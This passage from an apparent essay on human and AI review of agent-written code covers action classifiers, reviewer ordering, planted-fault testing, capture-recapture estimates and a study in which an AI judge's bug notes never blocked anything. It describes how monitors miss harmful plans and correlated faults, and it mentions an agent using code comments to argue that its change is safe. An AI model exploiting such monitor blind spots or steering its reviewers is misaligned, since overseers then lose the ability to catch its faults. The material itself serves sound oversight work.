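The classifier loses some information this way. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job without giving its number, and the agent tries to cancel job 123. The classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. It can also miss a harmful plan if each action looks harmless and the plan is visible only in the agent's reasoning. Anthropic regards monitoring the reasoning as a separate check that complements this one.

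Restricting what the classifier reads doesn't ensure that it understands the rest. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A similar problem can arise when one agent gives a task to another, because the first agent's instructions then appear where the user's messages normally would. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user asked for.

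The refund change would never reach this classifier. In the design Anthropic describes, the classifier doesn't check edits to files inside the project, since people can review them later. Leaving out the agent's account also doesn't protect against a mistake in the user's request, such as the thirty-second rule.

### Checking against separate records

Accounts departments have long avoided relying on one person's word by comparing the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice before paying a supplier. This check is called a *three-way match*. Suppose a company orders 100 chairs at €50 each, its warehouse records 80 arriving, and the supplier invoices it for 100. Three people who read only the invoice might all approve it, but one person who compares the three documents will see that the company is about to pay €1,000 too much.

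The method works because different people keep the records, and the supplier controls only the invoice. The method can't show whether the company needed the chairs. The choice of records matters for AI monitors too. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors reading the same source tended to be misled together.

For the refund change, a second reviewer who rereads the owner's request adds little evidence about what a missing reply means. Someone could settle that by taking last month's refunds that had no reply within thirty seconds and using the bank statements to count how many were paid. If any were, the rule is wrong, even if several reviewers found it reasonable.

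### An order for the refund change

The engineer from the other team could review the refund change in five steps. Someone other than the owner should prepare the material, as a case manager does in a forensic laboratory, and take facts from original records where possible.

| Step | What the reviewer reads | What the reviewer writes down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A neutral description of the task, the countries the shops sell to, what the checkout asks customers, the refund rules, the banks' instructions and the count from the bank statements | What the code should do if a bank doesn't reply or a card is closed |
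| 2 | The changed code and the tests, without the agent's description of them | Faults and questions, with a level of confidence for each |
| 3 | The owner's request | Where the code departs from the request, and where the request itself looks wrong |
| 4 | The agent's explanation and the owner's reasons | Any changes to the earlier notes, and the fact that prompted each one |
| 5 | Other reviewers' comments and any monitor's verdict | Further faults found on a second reading, then the decision |

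The reviewer decides what a missing reply means before reading about the thirty-second rule, and learns where the shops' customers live before seeing where the code sends their money. If the owner then says that banks always reply within thirty seconds, the reviewer can check this against the bank statements. The reviewer should withdraw a confident objection only after learning a new fact or getting the agreement of another person who hasn't read the explanation.

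The agent may have used code comments to argue that its method is safe, but removing every comment in the second step could hide useful information, such as what inputs a function takes. A practical compromise is to hide the pull request description and move any comments that defend the change to the fourth step.

Nobody appears to have tested this exact order on code written by agents. It combines findings from forensic science, breast screening and experiments with AI models. It takes more preparation than an ordinary review, so it suits changes that move money better than spelling corrections. It also can't help a reviewer who has already heard the owner's reasons. The owner can't follow the order either, because they wrote the request, but they can supply many of the facts at the start and answer the reviewer's questions once the reviewer has written them down.

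## Assigning reviewers and testing whether they work

The payments company can't prepare every review this carefully, so it has to decide which changes deserve the effort and who should read them. Later it has to find out whether the reviews catch anything.

### Choosing reviewers in five steps

1. Sort the agent's changes by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The effect matters here, not the code. An engineer can restore the old refund code in a minute but can't recall money that has gone to the wrong card. Neither the agent nor the person who made the request should do the sorting, because either might honestly call a risky change routine. A fixed rule is safer, such as one that puts every change to the refund code in the highest class.
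2. Name the fault most likely to cause the harm. It could be a broken local rule, a general error that any company's code might contain, or something that a person has a reason to overlook.
3. Choose the first reviewer for knowledge of the domain and the second for different errors. The person with the lower miss rate isn't always the one who adds more to an existing check, as the earlier comparison of the owner and the outsider showed.
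4. If the person who requested the change has something to gain from it, don't let them approve it.
5. Decide who settles a disagreement before anyone starts reading.

The refund change could contain all three kinds of fault.

| Likely fault | What the reviewer needs most | Example in the refund change | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken local rule | Knowledge of the domain | Refunds to another card for customers in the EU | The engineer who used to maintain the refund code |
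| General error | Different habits of error, or different evidence | Paying twice when a bank doesn't reply | The engineer from the other team, with a count from the bank statements |
| Conflict of interest | No stake in the result and a different manager | Approving the change to be rid of a chore | Either of these two, but not the owner |

The former maintainer would make a good first reviewer, and the engineer from the other team a good second.

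One objection should be enough to stop an irreversible change until somebody answers it with a fact. If the two reviewers still disagree, the decision should go to a third person who neither requested the change nor reports to those who did. A vote would be a bad way to settle it, since often only one reviewer knows enough to see the fault. When the company can easily undo a change, it can let the first reviewer decide and record the objection. It also needs a rule for disputes that nobody gets round to settling, and for irreversible changes the safe rule is to hold the change until somebody does.

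### An invented week

In one week the agent submits 200 changes, of which 150 are routine, 40 are important but reversible, and 10 are irreversible. An owner needs 15 minutes to review a change, while an outsider needs 45, mostly to learn what the code is for. If the owner requested the change, someone else who knows the code reviews it instead, and we assume for simplicity that this person also takes 15 minutes.

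| Class | Changes | Who reads them | Owners' hours | Outsiders' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 150 | A monitor reads all of them, and outsiders read 3 picked at random | 0 | 2.25 |
| Important | 40 | Owners | 10 | 0 |
| Irreversible | 10 | Owners and outsiders | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Total | 200 | | 12.5 | 9.75 |

The plan takes a little over 22 hours of people's time. Having an owner and an outsider read all 200 changes would take 200 hours, or five people working full time.

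Suppose the outsiders' manager halves their time to just under five hours. That is enough for six reviews instead of 13, so the outsiders drop the routine sample and four irreversible changes go out with only an owner's review. Suppose also that one irreversible change a week is faulty, owners miss 20% of these faults, and outsiders miss half of those that owners miss. With the full plan, a faulty irreversible change gets through about once every ten weeks. With half the outsiders' time, it happens about once every seven weeks, and with no outsiders, once every five.

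Giving the outsiders the six changes that could do the most harm is better than picking six at random. The company could also make some changes reversible, for instance by holding new kinds of refund for a day before sending the money, so that an owner's review is enough. Leaving the remaining four until next week doesn't work, because the backlog would grow by four every week.

If a page of facts about the domain halved outsiders' review time to about 22 minutes, the original 9.75 hours would cover 26 changes: all ten irreversible ones, the three routine ones and 13 of the important ones. But a reviewer who has started skimming also finishes in half the time, so the company should check that the miss rate hasn't risen.

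Three routine changes a week is a very small sample. If the outsiders find no faults in a year's worth, or 156 changes, a common rule of thumb gives the company 95% confidence that they would object to fewer than 1.9% of routine changes (3 in 156). If outsiders miss 40% of faults, the true share of faulty changes could still be as high as 3.2%, or nearly five a week. The sample is more useful for catching dangerous changes that someone has put in the wrong class. It also gives people a reason to take care, as the surprise backchecks did in Gujarat, provided nobody knows beforehand which changes an outsider will read.

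### Planting faults

All the miss rates in that week are guesses. A company can measure its own by planting known faults, as in the railway experiment.

Many airports do this to the staff who check X-ray images of baggage. A system called *threat image projection* adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners get frequent feedback on these planted threats, and the system records the share each screener catches. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they go back to work. The US Transportation Security Administration's web page *Covert Testing* describes a stock of tens of thousands of images, to which the agency regularly adds new threats.

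*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and about a third were rated unrealistic. In some, the software had put an object where it couldn't be, such as through the heel of a shoe. In others, it had put an object where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

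Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. The rate is still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on planted images also do better on a separate certification test.

Results can be very different when testers are actively trying to get past security. Fortune (2015) reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got weapons or explosives past airport staff in 67 of 70 trials. In one trial, a tester set off a metal detector, and the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The 88% and the 67 failures aren't directly comparable, because the undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint and took place in another country. But the undercover results are a reason not to treat a score on planted images as a measure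 of safety.

Who runs the test also matters. The US Government Accountability Office reported that TSA ran its own covert tests, in which role players tried to get past the screeners. When an independent contractor also ran tests, the results indicated that TSA's figures had probably overstated how well its screeners did. The payments company should therefore have someone outside the refund team plant the faults and record the results.

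Planting faults may improve reviewers' performance as well as measure it. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, such as in 2% of images instead of 50%, as Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Someone reviewing an agent that is usually right has the same problem.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. The T appeared in one display in ten. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and told the students each time whether they had found it, the students found more of the T's in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

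In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked more at shapes resembling the letter they had been seeing often, not because they inspected more of each display. Looking for letters is much simpler than reading code, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. Still, a company that plants only spelling mistakes and missing brackets could train its reviewers to look for those.

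The planted faults should therefore include mistakes the agent itself makes. The thirty-second rule is a good example, and the company can find others in customer complaints, withdrawn changes and payments that don't match the bank statements. It can also give the agent old requests whose pitfalls are now known and keep the attempts that get them wrong.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) cites an older argument that planted software faults are much easier to find than natural ones. Restoring real faults avoids much of this problem. In the inspections it analyses, researchers had put back faults that the documents' writers had made or that colleagues had discovered later in development.

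A planted fault must never reach a customer. The simplest protection is a lock that prevents the change from being merged into the main code, whatever the reviewers decide. One person should keep the list of planted changes. Reviewers should know that the company plants faults, but not when, and should learn soon after each one whether they caught it.

Comparing two reviewers takes many planted faults. If a reviewer misses 4 out of 20, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 42%, so 20 faults aren't enough to tell a 20% miss rate from a 40% one. With 100 faults, the range for a reviewer who misses 20 is about 13% to 29%. At two planted faults a week, reaching 100 would take about a year, so a small company may only be able to measure its owners as a group. If an owner and an outsider read the same planted faults without conferring, the company can also count how many both of them miss.

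### Estimating what both reviewers missed

The overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many unknown faults remain in the agent's real work, which planted faults don't show. Biologists count animals in the same way. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many of the next catch have a mark. Engineers apply this method, called *capture-recapture*, to software by treating each reviewer's list of faults as one catch.

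Suppose that over several months the owner finds 20 faults in irreversible changes, the outsider finds 15 in the same changes, and 12 of the faults are on both lists.

1. The outsider found 12 of the owner's 20 faults, or 60%.
2. If the outsider is just as good at finding all the other faults, then the outsider's 15 faults are 60% of the total.
3. The total is therefore 25.
4. Between them, the two people found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 faults, so about 2 remain.

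With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists and m for the number of faults on both, the formula is:

estimated total = n₁n₂ / m

The second step is the weak one because it assumes that a reviewer's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the other reviewer found it. Suppose the changes actually contain 35 faults, and 10 of them rest on an assumption that both reviewers share. Neither reviewer finds any of those 10, so their lists don't change and the estimate is still 25. The company believes that 2 faults remain when there are 12.

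The error correlation in this example is 0.4, within the range that Chen and Gorbett and colleagues measured between AI models. The estimate tends to be too low whenever the correlation is above zero. Two reviewers with exactly the same habits would produce identical lists, and the formula would then give an estimate of zero remaining.

Other things can also distort the overlap. Reviewers who talk to each other find more of the same faults, so both have to finish their lists before either sees the other's. Reviewers who look for different kinds of fault overlap less, which makes the estimate too high. Somebody also has to decide whether two comments describe the same fault, which isn't always obvious.

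Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on inspections by software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Each document contained between 15 and 29 known faults, so the researchers could compare the estimates with the actual number. They combined the inspectors' results into imaginary teams of two to six. The estimates were generally too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough by the researchers' standard. With three inspectors, the best version's estimates were typically 27% too low. For teams of four or more, the researchers recommended a version that allows for some faults being harder to find than others.

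Few companies will have four people review a change. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections by exactly two people, with 30 faults each time. Their preferred formula, which the statistician Chapman devised, corrects for small numbers and still works when the lists have nothing in common:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

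For the owner and the outsider, it gives 24.8 instead of 25. In one set of simulations, each inspector had a 45% chance of finding any given fault, and the typical estimate was only 3% too low. When a third of the faults were much harder to find, with a 5% chance for each inspector, the typical estimate was 33% too low. In that case, the two inspectors together found about 15 of the 30 faults on average and the formula gave a total of 20, so a company would think 5 faults were left when there were 15.

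El-Emam and Laitenberger nevertheless concluded that using the formula to decide whether to inspect again was better than never inspecting again, which was the usual practice. A wrong total can still lead to the right decision. In their example, a company wants to find at least 57% of the faults in a document. Its inspectors find 20 of the 30 faults, and a formula that is 20% too low puts the total at 24. The company calculates that it has found 83% of the faults when it has really found 67%, but both figures are above the target. The method is riskier when the real figure is close to the target. If the inspectors had found 15 faults and the formula had put the total at 20, the company would have passed the document with half its faults still in it.

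Reviewers therefore have good reason to look again when the estimate is high, but little reason to stop just because it is low. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most studies had evaluated the formulas and that the field still needed experience using them in practice. A company can also ask its reviewers how much they think they have missed. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' own estimates had a median error of zero, although individual estimates can be far off.

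### An AI judge whose notes had no effect

A review can fail even after the reviewer has noticed the fault. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They compared its built-in AI judge with people who read the full transcripts, including the agent's tool calls. The agent was in real use, but a program generated the test conversations.

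The judge rated each conversation on whether the agent understood what the customer wanted, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its service. It could also add a note about a suspected bug. A separate program, the *gate*, decided whether the conversation passed.

In the first batch, people found nine recurring problems, two of which the automated check had caught. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, but the check passed all of the conversations.

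In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate passed all 220. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't answer or broke a fixed rule, and it never used the judge's ratings or notes. The ratings also had no category for the most common problems. Of the notes, 114 described trouble with the customer's cart or with confirming an order, and the judge marked 113 of those conversations down for brand voice.

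Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 125 notes were correct, so the judge may have raised many false alarms. It also had difficulty with faults that are visible only across several messages. In one test, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's reply, a reviewer must remember what was in the cart. The generated conversations contained many situations like this, so the judge might do better with ordinary customers.

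The human reviewers missed faults too. When two of them separately read the same 80 conversations, one marked 15 as faulty and the other marked 9, with 8 in common. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is about 17, one more than the 16 they marked between them. The real number could be higher if both reviewers tended to miss the same kinds of faults.

The same failure could happen with human reviewers at the payments company. The engineer from the other team might write "what if the bank doesn't reply?" under the refund change, and the code could still go live because only the owner's approval counts. So when the company plants a fault, it should check whether the change is blocked as well as whether somebody commented on it.

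The number of alarms is also a poor guide to the number of faults. Let a be the share of changes that a monitor flags, c the share of faulty changes it catches and f the share of good changes it flags by mistake. Then:

share of changes that are faulty = (a − f) / (c − f)

Suppose the monitor flags 4 of the week's 200 changes, or 2%, and a test with planted faults shows that it catches 40%. If it never raises a false alarm, the estimated fault rate is 5%, or ten changes a week. If it wrongly flags 1% of good changes, the estimate falls to 2.6%, or about five a week. If the monitor flags nothing, the formula can't give an estimate above zero, however many faults there are. Zhang and colleagues point out that their gate was in this position, and that only a separate human check could reveal the true rate.

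### Signs that reviews have stopped working

Testing with planted faults is slow, so it helps to watch the everyday records for warning signs, though each sign can have a harmless cause.

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rates near 100% | The agent's work is good | Whether reviewers stop planted faults |
| Two reviewers who never disagree | The few faults are obvious | Whether one sees the other's verdict first, and whether they miss the same planted faults |
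| Outsiders' objections that are mostly misunderstandings | The outsiders are new to the domain | Which facts they lacked |
| Faults that only customers find | The fault appears only in live use | Who approved the change and what they had read |

The company can estimate how many objections to expect. If 5% of the 50 weightier changes are faulty and owners miss 20% of those faults, they should object about twice a week. The chance of no objections in four weeks would then be about 1 in 3,500, so if a month passes without any, either the agent has improved or the owners have stopped looking. The company shouldn't set a quota for objections, though. Briand and colleagues warn that if a company judges inspections by the number of faults found, inspectors may stop once they have found enough to pass.

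Some mistaken objections are normal. In another batch of the ordering agent's conversations, reviewers raised 147 possible problems, and a second check, designed to refute them, confirmed 85 and rejected 22. If most of an outsider's objections to refund changes are misunderstandings, the page of facts about the domain is the first thing to improve. Replacing the outsider with someone from the refund team would reduce the misunderstandings, but it could remove the only person who asks what a missing reply means.

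A fault that only a customer finds has passed every reviewer, so it deserves the most attention. If the change that caused it was classed as routine, the sorting rule may need revising. If an owner and an outsider both approved the change, the company has found a kind of fault that both can miss, and it can plant similar faults in later changes to see who catches them.
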